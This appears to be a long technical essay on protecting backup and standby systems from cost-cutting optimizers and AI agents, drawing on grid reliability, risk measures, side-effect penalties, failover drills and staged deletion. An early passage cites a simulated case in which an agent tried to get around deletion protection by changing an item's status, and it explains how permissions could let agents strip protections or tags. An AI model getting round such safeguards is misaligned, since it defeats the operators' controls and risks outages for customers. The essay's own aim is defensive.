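In the test account proposed earlier, which has ten abandoned machines and ten standbys, marking only the standbys lets an optimizer save $20,000 a month at no risk. Marking all 20 machines gives up that saving. If none are marked, an optimizer that deletes all 20 cuts the bill by $40,000 but adds $50,000 of expected losses. Marking everything is therefore better than marking nothing, unless a frustrated manager later removes all the marks at once. HashiCorp advises using prevent_destroy sparingly, partly because it blocks some legitimate changes.

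A mark may still fail if the agent can change it. In a simulated example in *LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an agent that couldn't delete a protected item tried to get around the protection by changing the item's status, and the system blocked the change. Whether a real system would block it depends on the agent's permissions. On RDS, the command that resizes a database can also switch off its deletion protection, so an agent that is allowed to resize databases can usually unprotect them too. Azure requires a separate permission to remove a lock, so an agent that can only resize machines can't remove one.

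Tags are often even easier to remove. Terraform normally restores a missing tag the next time someone applies the configuration, but HashiCorp gives an example of Terraform ignoring tag changes so that another program can manage the tags. With that setting, if an agent deleted a "standby" tag, it would stay deleted, and the next agent to review the bill would find an idle machine with nothing to mark it as a standby.

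## Can protection be written into the objective or the constraints?

A standby would not need a label to protect it if removing it made the optimizer's score worse. Designers can arrange this by adding something that a plain cost target leaves out: a penalty for risking outages, a ban on any arrangement that couldn't survive a failure, or extra weight on the worst months.

### Charging for the risk of an outage

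The simplest repair adds the expected outage loss to the bill. Let x be 1 if the company keeps the standby and 0 if it doesn't. With the earlier symbols for the monthly fee (c), the chance of failure (p) and the loss (L), the optimizer minimizes

cx + pL(1 − x)

With the usual figures, the total is $2,000 a month with the standby and $5,000 without it. A cost tool that used this formula would list the monthly savings from deleting the standby as −$3,000, not $2,000.

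The optimizer's decision now depends on p, the monthly failure rate, which a company can't learn from a few quiet years. The break-even rate is 0.4%, so the optimizer deletes the standby if someone enters 0.3% and keeps it if they enter 0.5%. On average, entering 0.3% costs the company $3,000 a month if the true rate is 1%, and entering 0.5% wastes $1,500 a month if the true rate is 0.1%.

A best guess that looks sensible can also give the wrong answer. Suppose an engineer knows only that the rate is between 0.05% and 2% a month, and considers each doubling within that range equally likely. Her median estimate is 0.32%, which gives an outage charge of about $1,580, so the optimizer removes the standby. But her mean estimate is 0.53%, which gives $2,640, so the standby should stay. The mean is the right figure because the expected loss is proportional to p.

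Britain's electricity grid has a real dispute of this kind. Heavy spinning machines, such as power station turbines, provide inertia, which is stored energy that slows the change in the grid's frequency when a large supply suddenly fails. The grid's operator, NESO, pays to keep inertia above a minimum. Its *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025* recommended lowering that minimum from 120 to 102 gigavolt-ampere seconds, which NESO expected would save £96 million a year.

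Suppose a collapse of the grid would cost £10 billion. The change then pays for itself if it raises the yearly chance of a collapse by less than 0.96 percentage points, or about one extra collapse a century. Nobody can tell from a few years of operation whether the increase is that small.

The regulator, Ofgem, commissioned an independent review of the proposal. Bell (2026), in *Review of NESO's frequency containment provisions*, supported the principle of multiplying each disturbance's impact by its probability and balancing the result against cost. He also broadly agreed that the grid could run with less inertia without unduly increasing risk, since batteries can now respond quickly to a sudden loss of power. But he found that NESO had not presented its evidence, including its evidence on probabilities, clearly enough to give people full confidence in the level of risk. Six of the 15 organizations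 that answered Ofgem's consultation were in favor.

In a later supplement, NESO said it takes the probabilities of ordinary failures from recent outage and fault data. It must estimate the probabilities of rare simultaneous failures statistically, and says it did so conservatively because the data are limited. Ofgem has since lowered the standard, according to *Rising grid constraints costs*, a comment by the law firm Browne Jacobson that criticizes the decision. Both sides accepted that inertia has value, and much of their argument was about a probability that neither could observe directly.

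### Requiring the system to survive a failure

A constraint avoids this argument at the moment of decision. Grid operators have long used the N-1 rule, which the *European Union Electricity Market Glossary* defines in terms of what remains after a failure. The elements still in operation must be able to handle the new situation without breaching the grid's safety limits. For machines that share a load, this becomes

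total capacity − capacity of the largest machine ≥ load

N+1 capacity satisfies this rule. So does a primary database with a full-size standby, because either database can carry the load alone. An optimizer that minimizes the bill under this constraint therefore keeps the standby for any p.

A constraint that requires a standby can be expensive. If the primary failed in only 0.1% of months, a standby that cost $2,000 a month would be worth paying for on average only if an outage cost at least $2 million. The constraint would make the company pay for the standby even if an outage cost less.

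The choice of which failures to guard against also depends on probability. Under the rule that *Contingency* quotes, each European grid operator classifies possible failures as ordinary, exceptional or out of range, partly by how likely they are, and lists the first two kinds. Under *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017), a grid is in an "alert state" if even one listed failure would breach the grid's limits. If a failure leaves the grid unable to survive the next one, the operator has to restore that ability as soon as reasonably practicable.

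Operators hold reserves of power on the same principle. If gᵢ is the supply that failure i would remove, the reserve R has to satisfy

R ≥ the largest gᵢ

On August 9, 2019, Britain's grid met this requirement but still had to cut off 1.1 million customers. Lightning struck a power line north of London at 4:52 p.m., according to the *Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (2019) by ESO, NESO's predecessor. The grid was holding 1,000 megawatts of automatic reserve.

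| Supply lost | Size | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Small generators that disconnected after the lightning | 150 MW | 150 MW |
| Hornsea offshore wind farm | 737 MW | 887 MW |
| Steam turbine at Little Barford power station | 244 MW | 1,131 MW |
| More small generators, as the frequency fell | 350 MW | 1,481 MW |
| Gas turbine at Little Barford | 210 MW | 1,691 MW |

The reserve could have covered any one of these losses, but together they exceeded it. An automatic scheme disconnected about 5% of demand to prevent a wider collapse. Customers had their power back within 45 minutes.

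Utility Week, a trade publication, reports that the largest single loss possible that day was 967 MW, so the reserve exceeded the requirement by 33 MW. Ofgem said this left a "narrow margin for error". It also found that the reserve was too small to also cover the small generators that might disconnect at the same time.

### Trimming to the limit

A program can learn to run close to such a limit too. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Learning-based Two-tiered Online Optimization of Region-wide Datacenter Resource Allocation*, simulated three data centers with 1,000 servers. The servers drew power and network connections through 15 main switchboards, any of which could fail. The program had to divide the servers among 20 groups of users. For each group and type of server, with y_f as the capacity behind switchboard f and C as the group's demand, the constraint was

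Σ y_f − max y_f ≥ C

Each group therefore had to have enough servers left if the switchboard that powered most of its servers failed. Training penalized the program for breaking this constraint but did not reward it for spare capacity beyond what the constraint required.

The program never broke the constraint in the reported tests, and it kept less spare capacity than the other methods in that comparison. Its median cost was about 38,000 in the study's units, compared with 44,000 for the conventional solver. Two simple rules for spreading servers evenly broke the constraint when demand rose. This is a good result for a company that wants to survive the loss of one switchboard cheaply.

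A constraint that protects against one failure may leave no margin for a second. Suppose a group needs 1,400 units of capacity and must still have that much after any one switchboard fails. The cheapest way to satisfy this constraint is to take 100 units from behind each of 15 switchboards, or 1,500 in total. After one failure the group has exactly 1,400. After a second it has 1,300, and some of its work stops. Someone who wants a margin for the second failure has to write it into the constraint, because a good optimizer will remove any margin that costs money and isn't required.

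People often leave a margin that no rule requires. Britain's official standard for electricity capacity allows supply to fall short for an expected three hours a year. The Panel of Technical Experts (2026), which advises the government, notes that since 2014 officials have chosen a higher level of security than the standard requires.

An optimizer that looks after the database would economize in the same way as the server program. The cheapest permitted arrangement depends on which failures the constraint names:

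| Failures the constraint covers | Cheapest arrangement likely to pass |
|---|---|
| None | The primary alone |
| Loss of one machine | A standby in the same data center |
| Loss of one machine or one data center | A standby in another data center |
| Those two, or accidental deletion | A standby in another data center and an earlier copy beyond the agent's reach |

Each row leaves the company exposed to the failures in the rows below it. A designer also cannot simply require the system to survive every combination of failures, because a system with 1,000 components has 1,000 possible single failures but 499,500 possible pairs. NESO's policy is not to take extra measures against all simultaneous failures, and in its 2025 report it reconsidered whether that was still the best value for consumers.

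A system can also satisfy the constraint only on paper. On April 28, 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power after rising voltage made one group of generators after another disconnect. Red Eléctrica, Spain's grid operator and an interested party, argued in *The SO presents its report* (2025) that events had "far exceeded the N-1 safety criterion". It had assumed in its usual calculations for the day that all generators would control voltage as the regulations required. The *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, found that some generators had not controlled voltage as required.

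The panel found several interacting causes. Spain's grid also had shunt reactors that could lower the voltage, but staff had to connect them by hand, and about 42% of their capacity was still unconnected a minute before the blackout. Automatic disconnection of customers, which had saved the British grid in 2019, started as designed but couldn't stop the collapse, because this time the voltage was too high.

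A rule that counts databases has the same weakness unless it leaves out standbys that haven't recently passed a test.

### Giving more weight to the worst months

If the primary fails in only 0.1% of months, the expected loss without a standby is $500 a month, and an optimizer that minimizes average cost will rightly delete the $2,000 standby. A small company that couldn't survive a $500,000 loss might still want to keep it.

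Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is a common way to express such caution. It is the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 1% of months. Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024), in *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*, give the formal definition. Let q_γ be the smallest loss that at least a fraction γ of months stay at or below. At confidence level α,

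CVaR_α = 1/(1 − α) × ∫_α^1 q_γ dγ

For the worst 1% of months, α is 0.99. Without a standby, q_γ is zero up to γ = 0.999 and $500,000 above it. The integral is therefore 0.001 × $500,000, or $500, and dividing by 0.01 gives an average of $50,000. With a perfect standby, every month costs $2,000, so the worst 1% average $2,000.

| | With the standby | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly cost | $2,000 | $500 |
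| Average cost of the worst 1% of months | $2,000 | $50,000 |

The two measures lead to opposite decisions. A company can also combine them, and the combined measure favors keeping the standby if the worst-1% figure gets a weight of just over 3% and the ordinary average gets the rest.

A popular programming shortcut averages every loss at or above q_α. This works when losses vary continuously, but it can fail when they don't. Here q₀.₉₉ is zero, so the shortcut averages all the months and gives $500, which favors deletion.

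An optimizer using CVaR still has to estimate p. When p is below 1%, the average loss in the worst 1% of cases is 100 times the expected loss, so the break-even failure rate falls from 0.4% to 0.004% a month. The optimizer would keep a standby for a failure it expected once in about 2,000 years. This leaves room for a large error in p, but it can also justify a lot of waste.

The company should apply the measure to its total loss, not to one machine at a time. A large firm might have 1,000 such databases that fail independently, with about one failure a month on average across the firm. In its worst 1% of months it would lose about $2.2 million without standbys, while standbys for all of them would cost $2 million every month. The benefit of a standby far exceeds its cost when the measure is applied to a single database, but the two are close when it is applied to the whole firm. This calculation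 leaves out common-cause failures.

### Learning about disasters from smaller losses

A learning program has to estimate the worst cases from examples, and it may see very few of those cases. In one of Davar and colleagues' tests, the program saw 2,000 outcomes at a time and tried to minimize the average of the worst 0.2%, which is four outcomes.

Their method uses extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that estimates very large values from moderately large ones. The program chooses a threshold u and fits a curve, the generalized Pareto distribution, to the amounts by which losses exceed it. The curve has a scale σ and a shape ξ, and a larger ξ means that enormous losses are more likely. If s is the share of losses above the threshold divided by 1 − α, then for ξ between 0 and 1

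CVaR_α ≈ u + σ/(1 − ξ) × [1 + (s^ξ − 1)/ξ]

For example, suppose 5% of a company's months bring losses above $10,000, with σ = $20,000 and ξ = 0.4. For the worst 0.1% of months, s is 50 and the formula gives about $358,000, even if no month on record was nearly that bad. If ξ is close to zero, the result falls to about $108,000. The extrapolation therefore depends heavily on the shape parameter ξ, which the program has to infer from limited data.

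Davar and colleagues tested the extreme-value method on a financial hedge. Like a standby, a hedge costs money in ordinary times and pays off when prices move sharply. The program chose how much of one kind of risk to offset. A brute-force search with a million simulations per setting found that offsetting about 60% was best. With 1,000 simulated price paths in each training step, the extreme-value method came much closer to that figure than simply averaging the worst results did. With 10,000 paths, its advantage shrank. Neither method reached the true optimum, because both are biased when the sample is finite. The extreme-value method also suited only programs with a few adjustable parameters, and this one had a single parameter.

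Pérez Mendoza and Godin extended the method to neural networks in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026). They trained two identical networks to hedge an option, a contract that could require a large payment if a share price jumped. Both minimized the average of the worst 0.1% of losses, but only one used the extreme-value estimate.

| Hedging loss (a negative number is a gain) | Ordinary estimate | Extreme-value estimate |
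|---|---|---|
| Average over 100,000 ordinary price paths | −1.31 | −1.31 |
| Average over 3,000 extreme paths | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| 95th percentile on the extreme paths | 49.22 | 35.46 |
| Worst loss on the extreme paths | 114.27 | 84.36 |

The second network did much better on the extreme paths, those with payments in the top 0.1%, and on average did no worse in ordinary conditions. It kept this advantage with both 50,000 and 400,000 training paths. Pérez Mendoza and Godin caution that a smaller loss in these selected scenarios doesn't mean an equal reduction in overall risk. They also chose how often the simulated price jumped, so the network never had to learn about jumps from a history that contained none.

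To value a standby, the method needs moderately bad outcomes to extrapolate from, but the database in the running example either works or causes a $500,000 outage. A record with no outages therefore contains no losses to fit. The method should be more useful to a company whose outages range from five minutes to a whole day, because the short ones provide some information about the long ones.

### Penalties for side effects

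The approaches so far require someone to name the failures or price them. Some researchers have looked for a general penalty that would discourage an agent from disrupting anything it doesn't need to. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract such a penalty from the agent's reward at every step:

reward − w × d(x; b)

Here x is the current state of the world, b is a baseline state, d measures how far the agent has moved the world from the baseline, and w is the penalty's weight.

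Their measure, relative reachability, counts the options that the agent has closed off. R(x; s) is 1 if the world is already in state s and shrinks with the number of steps needed to get there from x. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all the states in the set S:

d(x; b) = (1/|S|) × Σₛ max(R(b; s) − R(x; s), 0)

Attainable utility preservation, which Turner and colleagues proposed in 2019, replaces states with a set of n other goals. Vᵣ(x) is how well the agent could pursue goal r from state x:

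d(x; b) = (1/n) × Σᵣ |Vᵣ(b) − Vᵣ(x)|

Krakovna and colleagues tested both measures in small grid worlds. In one, the shortest route to the goal required pushing a box into a corner, where it could no longer be moved. An agent with no penalty took that route, while agents with a penalty based on either measure took a slightly longer one that left the box movable.

The baseline a penalty compares against matters as much as how it measures the difference. If the agent compares the world with its starting state, it may try to stop changes that other people make, such as an engineer retiring an old server. If it compares the world with what would have happened had it never acted, it may undo its own work. In one test, an agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt, then put it back to be smashed, because the vase would have been smashed if the agent had never acted. Krakovna and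 colleagues avoided both problems by comparing the world with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. But if a standby's rental lapses unless the agent renews it, doing nothing loses the standby, so the agent isn't penalized for letting it lapse.

Suppose an agent computes relative reachability in a world where the primary never fails. There are two states, one with the standby and one without, and the agent can rent a replacement in one step. With the study's discount of 0.99 per step, deleting the standby lowers the reachability of the state with the standby from 1 to 0.99. Averaged over both states, the penalty is 0.005. Without discounting, the penalty would be zero because the deletion is reversible.

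The agent in the grid-world experiments built its table of reachable states from the moves it had encountered, and it treated each action as having one fixed result. An agent that learned this way during months without failures would have no failure states in its table, so designers would have to add them.

How they do so makes a large difference. Take attainable utility with a single goal, to keep the service running for the next month:

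| World used for the penalty | Chance of success with the standby | Chance without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The primary never fails | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| The primary fails in 1% of months | 100% | 99% | 0.01 |
| The primary has just failed | 100% | 0% | 1 |

In the second world, the penalty outweighs the $2,000 saving only if w is above $200,000. The cost of an outage has the same threshold in the running example, so the designer must still multiply a probability by a loss. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps based on human feedback, which would be one way to supply that loss. In the third world, any w above $2,000 protects the standby however rare the failure is, much as the N-1 rule does. The penalty for deleting an abandoned test server would be zero in all three worlds, so the agent could still delete it.

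## How can a backup's value be shown before a real failure?

A penalty or a constraint protects a standby only if somebody knows which failures the standby covers and whether it would take over. A company can find out by deliberately causing a failure when engineers are ready to reverse it. Netflix (2011) compared this to puncturing one of your own tires in the driveway once a week to check whether the spare has air and you remember how to fit it. This would be expensive with a real car, but a program can cause failures in the cloud almost for free.

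In the inequality p × L × (1 − β) × a > c, a deliberate failure mainly measures a, the chance that the standby works when needed. It can also improve the estimate of L, the loss without a standby, by showing who depends on the database. It can't measure p, because the engineers chose when the primary would fail.

| Method | What it measures | Main cost | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore test | Whether a backup turns back into usable data, and how fast | Computer time and some staff time | Little, if the copy stays separate from the live system |
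| Failover drill | Whether the standby takes over and carries the load | Staff time | An outage if the switch fails |
| Planned outage | Who depends on a service | Lost work for those who do | Failures in services nobody expected to be affected |
| Chaos experiment | How a fault affects users, compared with a control group | Engineering work to build the tools | Errors for some real users |

### Restore tests and failover drills

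In a restore test, an engineer loads a backup onto a separate machine, checks that the data are complete and times the process. Grigorev automated a test like this after he lost his course platform. But restoring the data doesn't prove that the service will work. Voice of the DBA's *Expect the Unexpected with DiRT* (2019) describes disaster tests at a few companies where staff often practiced on systems that nobody expected to take over real work. It calls this "arguably not a good test, but better than nothing".

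In a failover drill, engineers stop the primary and let the standby do its work. Google runs company-wide drills every year under the name DiRT, and its account of them, *Weathering the Unexpected*, describes several backups that didn't help. In one drill, the organizers simulated an earthquake near Google's California headquarters by taking down a data center. Some teams moved their services to their own workstations, but these backups failed because the organizers had also disconnected the headquarters. Alerts were supposed to go to offices elsewhere, but redirecting them required a system that the drill had taken down. A program for tracking approvals switched over, but everyone who could approve anything was at the disconnected headquarters.

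In another drill, a data center had to run on its backup generators for a long time and needed a lot of diesel. Google had a written procedure for emergency spending, but the staff didn't know where to find it. They eventually found an employee willing to put the six-figure bill on a personal credit card. A test that only started the generators would not have revealed this problem.

The drills occupy hundreds of staff for several days, and they have caused accidental outages and sometimes lost revenue. Google therefore reviews each test in advance, requires a plan for reversing it, and has a command center watch all the tests at once. If a service's owners already know that it would fail, they can exempt it, but it counts as having failed. They can't exempt a service by claiming that it would pass. Google also recommends testing the failover of individual services all year round and saving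 the multi-day drills for complicated disasters.

A small company can work out how often to hold a drill. Suppose two engineers spend four hours on it, which costs $800. Suppose also that 1% of drills cause an outage costing $50,000, a tenth of the usual loss because the primary is healthy and the engineers can restart it. That adds $500, so a drill costs $1,300. If the standby breaks unnoticed once in ten years on average, and the company holds a drill every τ years, the yearly cost of drills and hidden failures is about

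$1,300/τ + $3,000τ

The total yearly cost is lowest, at $3,950, when the time between drills, τ, is √(1,300/3,000) years, or about eight months. Yearly drills raise the total only slightly, to $4,300, but monthly drills would raise it to $15,850, nearly half of the $36,000 a year that a perfect standby is worth after its fee.

Drills also show up in usage records. If a cost tool counts a database as idle after 93 days without connections, a standby that carries real traffic every three months will never look idle. Labeling the standby is cheaper, since quarterly drills cost about $2,000 a year more than drills every eight months, but the drills would still keep it from looking idle if somebody removed the label.

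### Planned outages

Chubby is a Google service that helps programs on different machines agree on which of them controls a shared resource. Its worldwide version failed so rarely that engineers built other services on the assumption that it would never fail. When it did fail, those services failed too, often in ways that Google's users noticed. According to Google's *Service Level Objectives*, the company therefore takes Chubby down on purpose in any quarter when no real failure has pushed its availability below target.

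Chubby, Google's lock service, had failed so rarely that engineers saw little reason to build a backup for it. A planned outage shows which services can't cope without Chubby, and does so soon after someone creates the dependency, when it is easier to fix.

*SLOs, SLIs, SLAs, oh my* (Ross and Rensin, 2017) describes a gentler version. Google had some servers, meant only for tests, that let outsiders reach experimental services. The support team could leave these servers broken for 48 hours. Over time, important services came to rely on them, and a few hours of downtime caused "widespread consternation". Now the servers' owners send out a warning every quarter and then block nearly all the services on them for several hours. They can lift the block quickly if something important breaks. Afterward, they get a list of the services that shouldn't have been there and then help move them.

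### Chaos engineering

Netflix regularly tests how its systems handle failures. Its program Chaos Monkey shuts down live servers at random during the business day, with engineers standing by. A larger version, Chaos Gorilla, simulates the loss of an entire AWS availability zone. Netflix calls this approach chaos engineering, which *Chaos Engineering* (2017) defines as experimenting on a system to build confidence that it can "withstand turbulent conditions in production". The article also describes Chaos Kong, an exercise that simulates the loss of a whole cloud region.

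*Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) describes a more precise experiment. One Netflix service records where each viewer stopped watching, and people should still be able to watch videos if it breaks. To test this, the experiment makes the service fail for a random 1% of users and compares them with another 1% who use an identical set-up without the fault. The main measure is how many videos start successfully in each group.

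Netflix limits the harm from its experiments by running them only on weekdays from 9 to 5, stopping them automatically if too many users have trouble, and letting them together affect at most 5% of the traffic in any region. The experiments have uncovered incorrect settings and some services that mattered more than their owners thought. But the tools took a team of one to four engineers about three years to build, and few other teams used them regularly at first. When Netflix automated the experiments, engineers still had to check by hand whether each reported weakness was real.

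An experiment covers only the fault that the engineers chose. Netflix once made a service return errors, and the rest of the system coped well. But the experiment hadn't simulated the fault behind another incident, in which that service's servers were missing from the directory that other programs use to find them. Stopping a primary database is likewise an easy test for its standby. That drill can't measure β, the share of failures that disable both machines, as a bad update installed on both could.

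Practitioners disagree about whether to run these experiments on live systems. A review, *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), found that some prefer separate test systems because of the risk to users, while others consider live experiments essential because test systems behave differently. The review generally favors live experiments if engineers can control the fault. The company in the running example has less control than Netflix, because its one database serves every customer and can't fail for just 1% of them.

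There is some evidence that simulating outages works. When AWS had a major outage in September 2015, many companies lost several hours, but Netflix was down for only a few minutes. Cameron (2018), in *How Netflix Adopted the New Mindset of Software Failure as the Rule*, credits its simulated outages. But this is one company in one outage, and Netflix had also worked hard to design a system that could survive losing some of its parts.

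Netflix also had a program called Janitor Monkey that looked for unused resources and disposed of them. Running a chaos program alongside a cleanup program can expose the cleanup program's mistakes. Suppose the chaos program stops every primary once a month. If an optimizer deletes a standby, the team finds out within a month, while engineers are at their desks and can restart a healthy primary. If primaries failed only naturally, at a rate of 1% a month, the team would wait more than eight years on average to find out.

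### Trial removal

Before deleting something, many companies run a different kind of test, called a "scream test", in which they make it unavailable and wait for complaints. Zalando adopted this after the typo that took its shop offline. Ocytko and Roccia explain that before closing an account, Zalando blocks its network traffic and disconnects its web addresses for a week.

Zalando's staff now do some deletions by hand because these deletions save little but could do great harm. The staff first check the account's costs over the previous seven days, and look for things to delete only if the total passes a threshold.

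Meta's SCARF, which also removes unused code, applies a similar test to stored data. Meta describes these steps:

1. SCARF searches the company's code for anything that refers to a type of data, and counts how often live services read it. It ignores reads by backup systems, which would otherwise make everything look busy.
2. If it finds no references and no reads, it notifies the team responsible. It doesn't wait for an answer, but the team can object.
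3. After a set time, it blocks all reads and writes, so any program that still needs the data gets an error.
4. After another wait, it deletes the data. If that was a mistake, many of Meta's systems have backups for a while.

In one year, SCARF removed 12.8 million types of data from 21 storage systems, far more than people could have reviewed one by one. Meta's engineers rarely find data in use that SCARF has misclassified as unused.

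Both methods are good at finding what is in use now. However, a one-week trial has only about a 0.2% chance of including the failure that would bring the standby into use, and a three-month trial has only a 3% chance. Meta reasons correctly that the longer something goes unused, the less likely its removal is to cause trouble, but for a standby this evidence builds up very slowly. Disconnecting the standby for a week also adds about $1,150 in expected outage losses unless someone can reconnect it quickly.

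Some standbys would survive these checks anyway. Blocking a hot standby's network traffic stops it from receiving changes from the primary, so a well-run database would raise an alarm. SCARF would keep data that an emergency program refers to, but it might first delete the program as unused code and then delete the data.

To find out whether a service needs its standby, the company has to disconnect the standby and then deliberately stop the primary. If the service stops too, engineers restart the primary and reconnect the standby. They have learned within minutes that the service needs its standby, which they would probably miss for years if they only disconnected the standby and waited.

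### Searching for an agent's rare mistakes

Tests of an AI agent can also produce too few failures. An agent that deletes a useful standby once in 10,000 cleanups would probably pass 1,000 random tests. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) studied this problem in programs that drove a simulated car and programs that kept a simulated human body standing. A typical body-control program fell once in 110,000 attempts, so testers would need more than 300,000 random tests, more than the number of attempts the program had trained on, to have a 95% chance of seeing a single fall.

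Uesato and colleagues instead used earlier versions of the same program, saved during training, which fell much more often. They trained a predictor on those failures to identify dangerous starting positions, then tested the finished program on the positions the predictor rated most dangerous.

| Tests needed | Driving, random | Driving, with predictor | Standing, random | Standing, with predictor |
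|---|---|---|---|---|
| To find one failure (median of five programs) | 1,000 | 5 | 110,000 | 33 |
| To estimate the failure rate within a factor of three | 11,000 | 750 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

For a typical program, the predictor reduced the number of tests needed to find a failure about 198-fold in driving and 3,100-fold in standing. The reduction was much smaller for estimating how often failures happen, because those tests have to cover every kind of failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) makes the same distinction for language models. The method also assumes that the finished program's failures resemble its earlier ones.

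Researchers have since adapted these ideas to language models. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling, which Frank and colleagues had used for network failures, to estimate the rate of harmful answers with a tenth of the usual samples. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz start from a model that extra training has made safer in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026). They mathematically reverse the effect of that training until failures become common, measure the failure rate, and extrapolate back to the safer model. With about 1,000 labeled runs, they estimated rates as low as 1 in 100,000, for which ordinary sampling can need hundreds of thousands of runs. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. The tests covered only short pieces of code from one small model,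 Qwen3-8B, and the method needs the model's internal probabilities before and after training. The developer can get these, but a company that rents the model usually can't.

Someone who can run only a few tests can also choose them better. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, used 824 recorded runs of an airline service agent. They weighted each failure by its consequences, from 1 for a failed lookup to 5 for a mistake in an irreversible action, and chose each test partly on the results so far. With 50 tests, this method found 3.5 times as much weighted failure as spreading the tests evenly. With 700, the advantage shrank to 23%. The airline agent failed often, so the study provides little evidence about very rare mistakes.

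Another option is to choose the hardest tasks. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) found that running a fifth of the tests on a set of programming problems revealed a median of 53 failures when the tests were chosen this way, compared with 27.4 when they were chosen at random. This would probably work less well for standbys, because deleting an idle machine is easy even when it is a bad idea. A better way to apply the 2018 method would be to find inventories that led an older or weaker agent to delete standbys, then test the new agent on them.

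### A staged procedure for removal

These tests can be combined into a procedure that an idle machine has to pass before anyone deletes it.

| Stage | What happens | When to stop and keep the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Dry run | The optimizer lists the machine but changes nothing. A program looks for references to it, and someone asks likely owners. | A reference or an owner identifies a current protective role |
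| Injected failure | Engineers stop the systems it might protect, one at a time, with the machine still connected | It takes over |
| Reversible shutdown | The machine goes off but keeps its disk and address. Engineers repeat the failures. | A service that survived before now stops |
| Delay | The machine stays off through at least one month-end | Somebody needs it |
| Deletion | Someone saves a final copy beyond the agent's reach, checks that it can be restored, and approves the deletion | The copy can't be restored |

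Suppose the standby in the running example has no label, and the engineer who built it has left. In the dry run, the optimizer lists removing it as a saving of $2,000 a month. The search doesn't cover the failover software's settings, and nobody on the database team recognizes the machine.

Two engineers take a fresh backup and stop the primary. Within two minutes, the standby is carrying all the traffic. They run it for an hour to check that it can handle the load, then switch back. Because the standby now has a known purpose and a test date, they assign it an owner, lock it against deletion, and cancel its removal. The test cost about $1,300, counting the risk of an outage. Deleting the standby would have cost an average of $3,000 a month.

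If the machine had stayed idle, it might have been abandoned, broken, or meant for a different failure, such as the loss of the data center. The engineers would check it for faults and test it against other failures before shutting it down.

Repeating the failure drill with the seemingly useless machines shut down identifies those that help without taking over. Some databases use a small third machine, called a witness, to confirm that the primary has failed. No customer traffic moves to the witness, so it would look useless in the first drill. In the second drill, with the witness off, the standby might not take over.

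An AI agent could do the dry run with read-only access. It doesn't need permission to delete anything until the last stage, which a company could reserve for a person.

The procedure is expensive if it tests one idle machine at a time, but one drill can test many. The test account proposed earlier has 30 busy machines, ten standbys and ten abandoned machines. Engineers could stop each busy machine once with all 20 idle machines connected, then shut down the idle machines that hadn't taken over and repeat the drills. At $1,300 each, the 60 drills would cost $78,000. Removing the ten abandoned machines would save $20,000 a month, so the company would recover the cost in about four months. Disconnecting a whole data center at once, as in Netflix's larger exercises, would need fewer drills, but a mistake would affect more customers.
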